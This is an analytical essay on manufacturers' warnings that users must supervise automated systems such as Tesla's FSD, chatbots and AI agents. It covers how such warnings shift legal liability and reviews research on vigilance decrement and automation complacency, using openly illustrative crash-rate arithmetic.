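# Warnings to supervise AI systems: human vigilance, product liability and the duties users can carry

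## What a warning to supervise asks for, and what it does

A supervision warning is a statement by the maker of an automated system that the user must watch the system or check its output, and step in when it errs. Carmakers give such warnings to buyers of systems that steer and brake. AI companies give them to users of chatbots and of agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as sending email or making purchases on a person's behalf. If users follow the warnings, they catch errors before anyone comes to harm. Whether or not users follow them, the warnings can also affect a court's later decision about who was at fault and who pays. A warning can have one of these effects without the other, and much of the argument over supervision warnings is about how often that happens.

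In March 2026 Tesla reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying out a Cybertruck with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and said the software "can give you back your freedom". In July it posted another, in which a 93-year-old woman runs errands and takes road trips to see her family. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the technology "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) compares these posts with Tesla's support page, where the company cautions that no FSD feature can replace an attentive driver. Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name after California regulators alleged that its marketing overstated the software's abilities.

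Some owners use the technology much as Tesla advertised it. In *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026), NPR described Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old Colorado driver who barely touches the wheel or the pedals on the winding road to her house. Landymore (2026) reported in *Elderly People Who Can’t Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas* that Tesla's North American account endorsed a video of a 71-year-old Cybertruck owner who says his eyes are getting bad.

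FSD is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. The car steers and controls its speed, but the human driver must supervise at all times and is, in the words of InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers*, "ultimately the one driving". Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* says that drivers must be ready to take over at any time. Tesla lists nine examples of situations that may require this, including construction zones, debris and unprotected turns across fast traffic. It says these are "only a fraction" of the possibilities, since the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal and straightforward". Drivers also must not rely on the driver monitoring system, the sensors and alerts that estimate whether they are paying attention. Tesla writes that the absence of an alert does not make it safe to stop paying attention.

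### A chatbot notice and an agent's terms

OpenAI gives people who use ChatGPT a much shorter instruction. The core of the advice in its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* is "Please check important information." The rest of the page is more useful, because it lists typical failures, such as invented quotations and citations, and tells users that the chatbot may express high confidence in a wrong answer.

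Users of OpenAI's agents have heavier duties. The company launched "dots" in September 2026, and *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, makes users responsible for the actions a dot takes for them, what it shares and what it buys. Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and communications.

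There is some tension between what OpenAI sells and what it asks of users. A dot is worth paying for because its owner can stop attending to some things and have, in the words of OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), "more time and attention for the things you care about". In its terms, OpenAI asks for some of that attention back, though the same post describes a separate check before dots act, so OpenAI is not leaving everything to the user. Tesla has gone further. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Now Recommends Sleepy Drivers Try FSD* (2025) relayed reports of in-car messages that suggest FSD to people driving manually when the cabin camera or lane sensors pick up signs of drowsiness. The messages therefore invite people to supervise FSD just when the car has detected signs that they would do it poorly.

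### Informing, instructing and allocating

A warning to supervise can inform the user of a risk, tell the user how to act, and allocate responsibility after harm. A single sentence may be meant to do all three, but it can succeed at one and fail at another because each depends on different conditions.

A warning informs readers only if they learn something useful from it. Anyone who has used a chatbot for a week knows that it makes mistakes, but not which of today's answers is mistaken, and a general notice doesn't identify it. Google's notice for its chatbot, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", has this limit. Microsoft presents the line as an example of good design on its page *Google Gemini*, where it also advises designers to test measures against overreliance on real users, because such measures can backfire.

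To instruct, a warning has to ask for something that people can do and can tell they have done. Tesla's manual describes seven limitations of FSD, from missing pedestrians to failing to signal before a lane change, and follows each with the same sentence telling the driver to always pay attention and to take control immediately if necessary. The descriptions are informative, but a driver can never finish paying attention, and people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. OpenAI's "appropriate" oversight has a different weakness, because a user who has supervised too little may find out only when something has gone wrong.

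To allocate responsibility, a warning only has to exist before the harm and be broad enough to cover whatever happened. Nobody has to have read it. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for example, a person agrees to the terms by using the service. A broad warning informs users poorly but protects the company well. If Tesla warned drivers only about construction zones, a driver who crashed somewhere else could complain that nobody had warned them. "You are always responsible for safe vehicle operation" prevents that complaint. The passage on driver monitoring also makes it harder for a driver who looked away to argue that the absence of alerts was reassuring. Both statements are also true and worth telling a driver.

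When Tesla launched the beta version of FSD, it warned drivers that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". A writer at Edmunds, the car-buying guide, observed that Tesla was still trusting drivers to read and follow the disclaimer, and doubted that their behaviour so far justified that trust. The writer also noted that Tesla had successfully used its disclaimers to distance itself from past accidents.

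The clearest example of a sentence that assigns responsibility without informing users is in the Copilot terms that took effect in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) said that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" and that users were "solely responsible" for any actions they asked it to take. Elsewhere in those terms, Microsoft told people to check Copilot's information before making decisions, which implies that they would use it for more than entertainment. Microsoft has since confirmed that the wording needs updating, ITPro reported. In August, Microsoft (2026) listed research, shopping and sending email among Copilot's intended uses. Users could not have learned from the entertainment clause what Copilot was for or how to use it safely, so its only plausible purpose was to limit what they could blame on Microsoft.

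OpenAI assigns risk to users more openly. Under its Terms of Use for individuals, people use ChatGPT's output at their "sole risk", and OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. The cap applies only as far as the law permits, and residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. If the cap holds, a subscriber who loses several thousand dollars through an error has little reason to bring a claim.

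### Watching a process and checking a result

The instruction to supervise covers two different jobs. A driver using FSD watches a process continuously, at a pace set by the traffic. The error and the crash may be a second apart, and a driver who misses that moment cannot go back to it. A person reading a chatbot's answer checks a finished output. They can open the cited page or wait until tomorrow, and in most cases nothing bad happens until somebody acts on the answer. Checking is difficult mainly because it takes effort and sometimes expertise, but it does not require a person to stay alert for hours for an event that rarely happens.

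Agents ask users for both checks and supervision. OpenAI's older ChatGPT agent asks users to confirm high-impact actions, which is a check, and has a "watch mode" on certain websites, where OpenAI requires the user to supervise. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the December 2026 announcement that extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, includes an everyday example in which a dot notices a price cut on a television and starts a refund request once the owner approves. A person can judge a small, finished proposal like this in a few seconds.

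In *Use Claude Cowork safely*, its guidance for the Cowork agent, Anthropic tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" but should look for odd patterns, such as the agent opening files they never mentioned. Scheduled tasks run unattended, so Anthropic advises users to review the results after each run. It also advises them not to schedule purchases, messages or anything else that is hard to undo, since a later review can't recall a sent email. Users nevertheless "remain responsible for all actions" the agent takes on their behalf, including scheduled tasks.

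Anthropic therefore holds users responsible for more than it expects them to notice. This is more reasonable than it sounds because, by Anthropic's account, the damage an agent can do depends almost entirely on what it can read and what it is allowed to do, and the user has a large say in both. Someone who connects a folder of bank records, for example, has made a choice that Anthropic could not make for them. But users choose an agent's permissions once, with time to think, and a person may do that well while being very bad at catching a bad command in the middle of a task.

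### When a warning becomes a liability shield

In the United States, a person injured by a product can sue its maker for a design defect, a failure to warn, or both. A design defect is a flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous even when it is built as intended. A plaintiff might argue, for instance, that a driver-assistance system lets people look away for too long. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the product was defective because its warnings or instructions were inadequate. Under comparative fault, responsibility is divided, usually in percentages, among those who caused the harm. A supervision warning can help the maker on all three issues. It is evidence that the maker warned, it supports the argument that the design was reasonable given an attentive user, and it gives the jury a rule that the user broke. The warning is not always enough to avoid liability. In *Benavides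 v. Tesla*, a Miami jury in 2025 held Tesla's Autopilot system partly responsible for a fatal crash.

A liability shield is a warning or disclaimer that moves blame or cost to the user without a matching fall in harm. Identifying one means asking whether the warning changes what users do and whether it changes who pays. A warning that makes users behave more safely is a safety measure, even if it also protects the maker in court. One that changes neither behaviour nor payment is clutter. A warning is a shield when it shifts costs to users but leaves their behaviour roughly the same. The distinction is a matter of degree. A notice that prompts one user in fifty to check an answer, and leaves the other forty-nine to bear their own losses, is still mostly a shield.

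Both questions need evidence beyond the warning's text. Answering the one about behaviour requires observing people with and without the warning, or at least observing what they do when it is in force. Answering the one about payment requires looking at verdicts and settlements, and ideally having some idea of the claims that nobody brought because the terms made them look hopeless.

Neither question concerns motive. A warning can be a liability shield without being intended as one, although Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) used the phrase in connection with OpenAI's efforts to insulate itself from claims, which suggests a purpose. If drivers cannot comply with "always pay attention", the injuries and the legal consequences are the same whether the engineer who wrote it was sincere or cynical. A warning written only to please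 the company's lawyers is not a shield if it makes people careful.

### The case for an imperfect system with a supervisor

The strongest reason to sell a system with such a warning is that an imperfect system under some supervision may be safer than no system at all. Suppose a person driving unaided has *h* crashes per million miles. Suppose the automated system makes *e* errors per million miles that would each end in a crash if nobody stepped in, and the driver catches a share *c* of them. Leaving aside crashes that a driver causes by taking over wrongly, the system reduces crashes whenever

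*e* × (1 − *c*) < *h*.

With made-up figures of *h* = 2 and *e* = 10, a driver who catches 90% of the errors has one crash per million miles instead of two. This argument does not depend on perfect attention, so critics do not answer it by pointing out that drivers' attention lapses. Similarly, a half-checked chatbot answer may serve a person better than no answer if they had nobody else to ask.

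The argument is sensitive to *c*, though. At 70%, the same driver has three crashes and is worse off than with no system. The argument also supports the combination of system and supervisor, not necessarily the warning. If drivers would have caught 88% of errors without being told to, and catch 90% after reading the manual, the warning accounts for only two percentage points.

Old age could shift the inequality in either direction. Older drivers may crash more often unaided, which leaves more room for improvement, but they may also catch fewer of the system's errors. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, argued that slow reactions or failing sight make people "a poor backup for the software". Older drivers and the software may also make mistakes in the same situations. University of Iowa researchers found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those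 aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. Federal regulators opened an investigation of FSD in 2025 after reports that included six crashes in which cars using it had run red lights. A supervisor is most useful in situations that the person handles well and the system handles badly, and an 87-year-old may not handle red lights well.

The right comparison also depends on what the person would otherwise do. Musk's claim of "safer mobility" could well be true for someone who would keep driving unaided. If the person would instead have stopped driving and relied on family for lifts, FSD adds independence, but it also adds miles on the road with a weak supervisor. It is unclear how many buyers belong to each group. Landymore quoted Johnathon Ehsani of Johns Hopkins University as saying "We know nothing" about how people are adopting and using these cars.

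## Why attention fails when people watch for rare events

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They had extensive training and obvious reasons to do the job well, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his results in 1948.

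Mackworth's participants watched a six-inch pointer, like a clock hand, move one step per second around a blank white surface. They had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour, so roughly one movement in 100 to 150 was a skip. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

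Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Other laboratories found similar declines from different starting points. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research by psychologists at Dalhousie University, redraws three early curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

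A ten-point drop in the share of errors caught can determine whether a system makes driving safer. With the made-up crash figures from the previous section, a supervisor who catches 85% of the errors has 1.5 crashes per million miles and is safer with the system. At 75%, the same person has 2.5 and would be safer without it. Laboratory percentages don't transfer directly to cars, but a small drop in attention could make a supervisor near the break-even point less safe with the system than without it.

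Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. Feedback on how well people were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline, and Noyes adds that shorter watches and, in the short term, amphetamines could do the same. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement*.

That last finding needs a qualification, because Mackworth exhorted people in more than one way. In one condition, participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. After an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. In another, he told participants beforehand that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, when they should be on high alert and expect more signals. Shalev reports that this briefing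 had no effect. The Dalhousie psychologists count the telephone call as an interruption, like a break, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the interruption from that of the encouragement.

An owner's manual is much more like the briefing than the telephone call, because the driver reads it, if at all, long before it matters. Mackworth's results therefore give little reason to expect that a written instruction to stay alert will work. The people in his danger-zone condition had heard the instruction that same session and could see on a display when it applied, but they watched no better. An alert from a driver monitoring system is more like the telephone call and may work better for that reason.

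### Missing a signal and declining to report it

A detection rate alone can't show why people miss signals. Someone may fail to tell a signal from the background, or may half-notice it and decide not to say anything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two quantities. Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well a person tells signal from noise. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a signal. (It is unrelated to the *c* in the crash inequality, which stood for the share of errors a driver catches.)

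Suppose that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that a signal has occurred. The amount varies from one event to the next along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. It averages −*d*′/2 for non-signals and +*d*′/2 for signals, so *d*′ is the distance between the two averages. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds *c*. It follows that

hit rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

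false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The hit rate is the share of signals that the watcher reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals that the watcher wrongly reports as signals.

| Watcher | *d*′ | *c* | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Reluctant to report | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
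| Less sensitive | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

Reluctance to report and lost sensitivity both reduce hits, but reluctance also reduces false alarms, while lost sensitivity increases them.

The results are harder to interpret when a person stops looking some of the time. Suppose the fresh watcher in the table pays attention 60% of the time, performing as well as before, and reports nothing during the rest. Hits fall to 50% and false alarms to 10%. Those figures give a *d*′ of about 1.3 and a *c* of about 0.65, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the watcher had become both less sensitive and more cautious.

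Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether people on watch become less able to detect a signal or start to need more evidence before they report one. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers need more evidence, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett instead emphasised that watchers decide whether to attend to the display at all. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman seemed to settle much of the argument. He had people listen for faint changes in sound, and their sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly and they had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In all of his conditions, listeners grew more reluctant to report a change. But when Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995, they found losses of sensitivity in the great majority, across many kinds of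 task.

Much of that evidence is limited because watchers in most experiments raise hardly any false alarms. If *d*′ is 4, moving the criterion from 1 to 2 cuts hits from 84% to 50% and false alarms from about one in 740 non-signals to one in 30,000. An experimenter who presented a few hundred non-signals might well record no false alarms in either case, and could then mistake greater reluctance to report signals for lost sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, regard this as a major limitation of vigilance research and want tasks that produce more false alarms.

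David Thomson and colleagues tried such a task in 2016. People watched a stream of words for four-legged creatures, and the experimenters included some creatures without four legs as lures, which are easier to report by mistake. When they compared responses to only the targets and lures, people still grew more reluctant to report, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the literature, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that sensitivity loss should not be rejected altogether. A newer method, which compares detection of strong and weak signals early and late in a watch, at first found growing reluctance, loss of sensitivity and lapses of attention. Later studies with the same method found only reluctance and lapses to be robust, according to another review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). On present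 evidence, people on watch do become more reluctant to report and do stop paying attention at times. Whether they also get worse at telling targets from other items while paying attention probably depends on the task.

When signals are rare, it is fairly sensible to be reluctant to report them. If one event in 1,000 is a signal, the fresh watcher in the table raises about 190 false alarms for every signal caught, and the reluctant one about 45. The psychologist A. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found support for the idea that people start by overestimating how often signals occur, then report fewer to match what they experience. A driver who brakes at every doubtful shadow will presumably learn to brake less often too.

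A maker could help reluctant drivers with a written instruction to take over whenever they are in doubt, and a needless takeover usually does little harm. The instruction helps less when a driver's mind has wandered, because that driver isn't in doubt about anything.

### Why the decline happens

One long-standing explanation is that watching is hard work because attention draws on a limited capacity that continuous use depletes. Grier (2003) treats vigilance as effortful and suggests reducing the information-processing demands and stress of such tasks.

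The strongest support for this view comes from experiments that vary the events between signals. People detect fewer signals when non-signals come faster, even if experimenters hold the proportion of signals constant. If people merely found watching dull, a busier display should keep them awake. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, so that they can't rest their eyes between them. In a 1981 experiment, Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic. The trainees' performance then held steady on those tasks but declined on tasks that still took effort.

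Other psychologists think that watchers have too little to do. Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people doing a repetitive task slip into responding automatically and become prone to lapses. This would explain why J. A. Adams and his associates found little or no decline over several hours when people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once. Those people missed plenty of signals, but no more at the end than at the start. But when Jerison had people monitor three displays, their performance deteriorated from the first signal onward. Extra complexity can evidently reduce the decline or make it worse, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the problem "perplexing".

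Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that automatic responding doesn't explain declines in complex, engaging tasks, and that depletion doesn't explain how quickly the decline sets in or how quickly people recover after a short break. The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to explain by depletion, because it is unclear what a message could have replenished.

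In 2015, Thomson and colleagues suggested a compromise in which people keep their capacity for attention but gradually lose executive control, the ability to keep that capacity on the task and suppress competing thoughts. This fits the telephone call fairly well, since a reminder could restore the goal without restoring energy. Sharpe and Tyndall object that this account still doesn't explain why lapses are inevitable, but whether they are inevitable is part of the dispute.

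Explanations that rely entirely on daydreaming must also account for the decline in attention seen in jumping spiders. In a 2019 experiment that *The vigilance decrement* describes, the spiders' detection rate fell from 57% to 40% over three periods of about four minutes, while humans' fell from about 80% to 70%. Caffeine reduced the spiders' decline, as it does in people, which suggests that arousal is at least part of the cause.

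The Dalhousie psychologists doubt that any single explanation will cover all the data, and think that several causes often operate together. This seems right, since critics of each account have easily found an experiment that doesn't fit it. Designers therefore have no simple rule, because giving a supervisor more to do may help or harm. The position is clearer for someone writing a warning, because none of these theories attributes the decline to people not knowing that they should pay attention.

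### Watching for a living

Professionals seem to have this problem too. In *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer (2026) reviewed studies from military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and aquatic safety settings. Performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes, and the effects were large, with a partial eta squared often above 0.7. That statistic is the share of variation in performance associated with time on watch, after excluding variation due to other factors. It doesn't mean that people missed 70% of signals, and a small decline can produce a high value if nearly everyone shows it.

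The evidence base is narrower than those numbers suggest. The review found only twelve studies, and they relied heavily on laboratory simulations.

Lifeguards are a useful comparison for drivers because both scan a busy scene for signs of danger that may be ambiguous. Sharpe and Tyndall report that vigilance dropped significantly among highly trained lifeguards within ten minutes of continuous monitoring. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, put the earliest decline at five minutes. Experience, working memory and the number of bathers all affected the size of the decline, but none eliminated it. Benjamin Sharpe is the lead author of all three reviews and of the lifeguard research they cite, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

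Some other occupational evidence is less relevant than it looks. Radiologists take longer and make more mistakes after overnight shifts, but this may reflect lost sleep more than time spent watching. Sharpe and Tyndall also cite a US National Transportation Safety Board analysis in which vigilance failures contributed to about 20% of aviation incidents, even with several crew members present. Incident records leave out most of the problems that crews caught, so they can't show how often vigilance fails.

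There is also evidence, some of it very old, that regular breaks can help people stay attentive to rare events. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 red lamps that lit in sequence, four a second, and pressed a button when one failed to light. There were 24 failures an hour, or about one in every 600 steps. Trainees who watched for 90 minutes without stopping did markedly worse after the first half-hour and never recovered. Those who left the booth for ten minutes between half-hours kept detecting failures at a high, almost constant rate. This remained true with six failures an hour, or one in every 2,400 steps.

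Working with a partner also helped, but only when the two could discuss the signals. These pairs kept detecting signals at a high rate for the full 90 minutes, while trainees who could talk about anything except the signals declined as those working alone did. Some of the advantage of discussing the signals came from the scoring, because Bergum and Lehr gave each pair that could do so a joint score. Supervision by an officer was also among the most effective measures. Overall, Bergum and Lehr favoured a motivational explanation of vigilance.

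A lone driver has no partner or officer, but could copy the rest schedule by stopping, or perhaps by steering manually for ten minutes in every forty. However, the trainees rested during their breaks, and those experiments did not test switching to a different demanding task.

### How far the laboratory resembles the road

One objection is that driving is unlike watching a clock. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) listed 18 features of classic vigilance tasks, such as an isolated person, rare signals and a prolonged watch, and checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance against them. Tasks consisting of normal driving shared only 36% of the features on average, and the paper concluded that there was little overlap.

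That figure is a good reason not to treat Mackworth's percentages as measurements of motorway driving. It is weaker evidence that drivers are different, because the publications left another 46% of the features unspecified and the driving tasks clearly departed from the classic pattern on only about 18%. Ordinary driving also gives a person something to do every few seconds. Level 2 driver assistance takes over the steering but still requires the person to watch, so supervising it is probably closer to Mackworth's task than ordinary driving is. Sharpe and colleagues call passive monitoring of automation "perhaps the worst possible fit for human attentional architecture", and automation complacency, the reduced checking that comes with reliance, may make the monitoring worse.

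Detecting signals may be harder on the road than in the laboratory in some ways and easier in others. Grier notes that signals typically make up 2% to 5% of events in experiments and may be rarer outside them, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. But a swerving car is much easier to notice than a skipped step. People detect signals more easily when they are larger or last longer. The benefit of longer duration continues up to about four seconds, but a driver may have less time than that.

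Experience might make up for some of the loss. Randall Mumaw and colleagues argued in 2000 that nuclear operators use their knowledge of the plant to monitor it strategically. An experienced FSD user could similarly relax on an empty highway and concentrate at the junctions where the car has erred before. This is reasonable, and it works as long as failures occur where the driver expects them, but Tesla's warning about sudden swerves suggests that some will occur elsewhere.

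The strongest objection for makers is that a warning might at least motivate people to try. Sharpe and colleagues accept that motivation affects vigilance but describe the effect as modest, which is hard to reconcile with the strong results at Fort Bliss. The officer in the room there may have done more than motivate the trainees, since his presence also kept reminding them of their task. The radar crews over the Bay of Biscay were already motivated, and drivers already have a strong motive to avoid crashing, so it isn't clear how much a sentence in a manual could add.

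### Impossible or unreliable

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge overstated how badly attention fails in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", where she cited Mackworth for the claim that it is "impossible for even a highly motivated human being" to keep up effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens. Writers on automation have repeated the word "impossible" since. But Mackworth's participants lost only about a tenth of their accuracy in half an hour, and the rested trainees at Fort Bliss hardly declined.

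Sharpe and Tyndall defend a narrower claim, that *perfect* vigilance, which they define as absolute, uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings, is impossible. They cite evidence that attention rises and falls several times a second and that even expert meditators have lapses. They are very probably right, but a driver does not need perfect vigilance, and a dip lasting a fraction of a second will rarely matter. Sharpe and colleagues concede that nobody has yet proved there is a hard limit on how long people can watch usefully.

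Sustained vigilance is unreliable. People can watch well for a while, and for longer with rest and feedback, but they can't guarantee to be attending at the particular second when something goes wrong. Only the literal demand in Tesla's manual to "always" pay attention is impossible to meet. Supervision is still useful, since a Level 2 system is plainly safer with a driver watching than with an empty seat. A maker that warns users to supervise can therefore expect this to prevent some crashes, but should also expect misses from careful people who have read the manual and are trying to follow it.

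## How reliable automation makes its supervisor worse

Mackworth's participants had to find every skipped step themselves. People who supervise automation have a further reason to look less often, because the machine usually gets things right. Improving a system may therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator still has to do whatever the designer can't work out how to automate, as well as monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

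People monitor poorly when little happens. Bainbridge concluded that plants need automatic alarms for rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and operators won't closely watch one that has worked for years. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also saw a problem besides boredom. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, then asks a person to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster than the person, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. This problem matters less for driving, because anyone can see that a car is heading for a barrier.

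To take over, an operator also needs recent practice and an up-to-date picture of the process. A practised operator makes a few smooth adjustments, while one who has spent months monitoring may overshoot and then can't easily tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own adjustments. In manually run plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to intervene at once has no time for that, and the task usually demands more skill than normal because something has gone wrong.

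Operators get less practice as automation improves. Bainbridge therefore thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later operators would lack those skills. Most people who supervise automated cars today also learned by driving manually.

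Bainbridge did not measure how fast skills fade. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had people alternate between manual and automated control of simulated flight tasks every ten minutes, and found no lasting loss of performance when they returned to manual control. Ten minutes is too short to test what happens over months, but the result is compatible with Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift.

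Bainbridge's advice was stricter for failures that develop within seconds and without warning. She wrote that these need a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By that standard, Level 2 driver assistance looks doubtful, because it leaves some very fast failures to the driver. Drivers without automation are already steering and watching the road when a hazard appears, though carmakers could fairly reply that they too have always had to react within seconds. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with a task that only someone already in control can do.

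### Complacency in the laboratory

Ten years after Bainbridge's paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured how well people supervise an imperfect machine. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while a computer monitored a set of gauges.

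Parasuraman and colleagues had described this design in their 1992 report, with 24 participants. In every ten-minute block, pointers on the gauges strayed off centre 16 times. The computer corrected most of these faults, and the participant had ten seconds to notice any it missed and press a key. For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at 14 of the 16 faults for half of the group and nine for the other half. For the second group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

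People whose computer varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose computer had constant reliability caught about as many in the first block, but their detection rate stayed low while the other group's rose. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group improved but did worse than the variable-reliability group, even though both had performed equally well when practising the task by hand.

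The experimenters had given all of these participants a kind of supervision warning. They told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it and respond to anything it missed. But the experimenters also told them to focus on the other two tasks, so the message was mixed, like those Tesla and OpenAI give their customers.

The experiment is better evidence about consistency than about reliability. Within the constant group, people did about equally well whether the computer caught 88% of faults or 56%. They became complacent even when the computer missed nearly half the faults, as long as its rate stayed constant. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have failed to detect a real effect of reliability.

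Other research suggests that reliability does matter. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, summarised this research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, and researchers have found complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Sharpe and colleagues predict the same with AI, and think operators will probably disengage further as it becomes more reliable. A system that fails once in a thousand hours will seem perfectly consistent to almost everyone who uses it.

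Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored the gauges very well when that was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. The complacent participants could evidently still watch the gauges but were directing their attention elsewhere. This was sensible to some extent, because in the 1992 report, automating one task improved people's performance on some of the others. A supervisor who checks everything as if the machine weren't there loses that benefit. Bainbridge described a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operator made all the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer's.

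The simulator results give a carmaker little reason to assume that drivers will supervise well if they do nothing else. The simulator's computer missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes, which often reminded people that it needed watching. Drivers may go months without such a reminder, and they have phones, passengers and their own thoughts to distract them.

Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people with an imperfect decision aid overlook problems that it fails to flag or follow its wrong advice. This is discouraging for anyone who writes warnings, though it applies more directly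 to software that gives advice than to a car that steers itself.

In the experiment, people supervised better when the machine's reliability went up and down, but a carmaker couldn't sell a car that became less reliable every ten minutes to keep drivers alert. Bainbridge had already advised against adding artificial computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system. Handing the driving back to the person at intervals seems more practical and would also preserve some skill.

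### When a worse supervisor is still safer

Better automation can make travel safer even when it makes the supervisor worse. As in the earlier crash inequality, the risk depends on the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the supervisor misses. Suppose a system fails once in 100 hours and its driver catches 80% of the failures. The maker improves it until it fails once in 1,000 hours, and the driver, who now relies on it more, catches only 30%. Missed failures still fall from 2 to 0.7 per 1,000 hours. These figures are made up, but the direction of both changes is realistic.

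| | Failures per hour | Share caught | Caught per hour | Uncaught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 0.01 | 80% | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Improved system | 0.001 | 30% | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |

Uncaught failures fall by 65%, although the driver now misses most failures. Even if the driver stopped watching altogether, there would be half as many crashes as before. A driver who catches 80% of failures already misses a fifth of them, so the missed share can grow at most fivefold. Any improvement that cuts failures by more than a factor of five therefore makes the car safer, however inattentive the driver becomes.

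Smaller improvements in reliability can increase uncaught failures. If failures fell only to one in 300 hours and the driver's detection rate still dropped to 30%, uncaught failures would rise from 0.002 to about 0.0023 per hour. The calculation also assumes that the remaining failures are as easy to catch as the old ones, and that drivers don't start using the system on harder roads because they trust it more.

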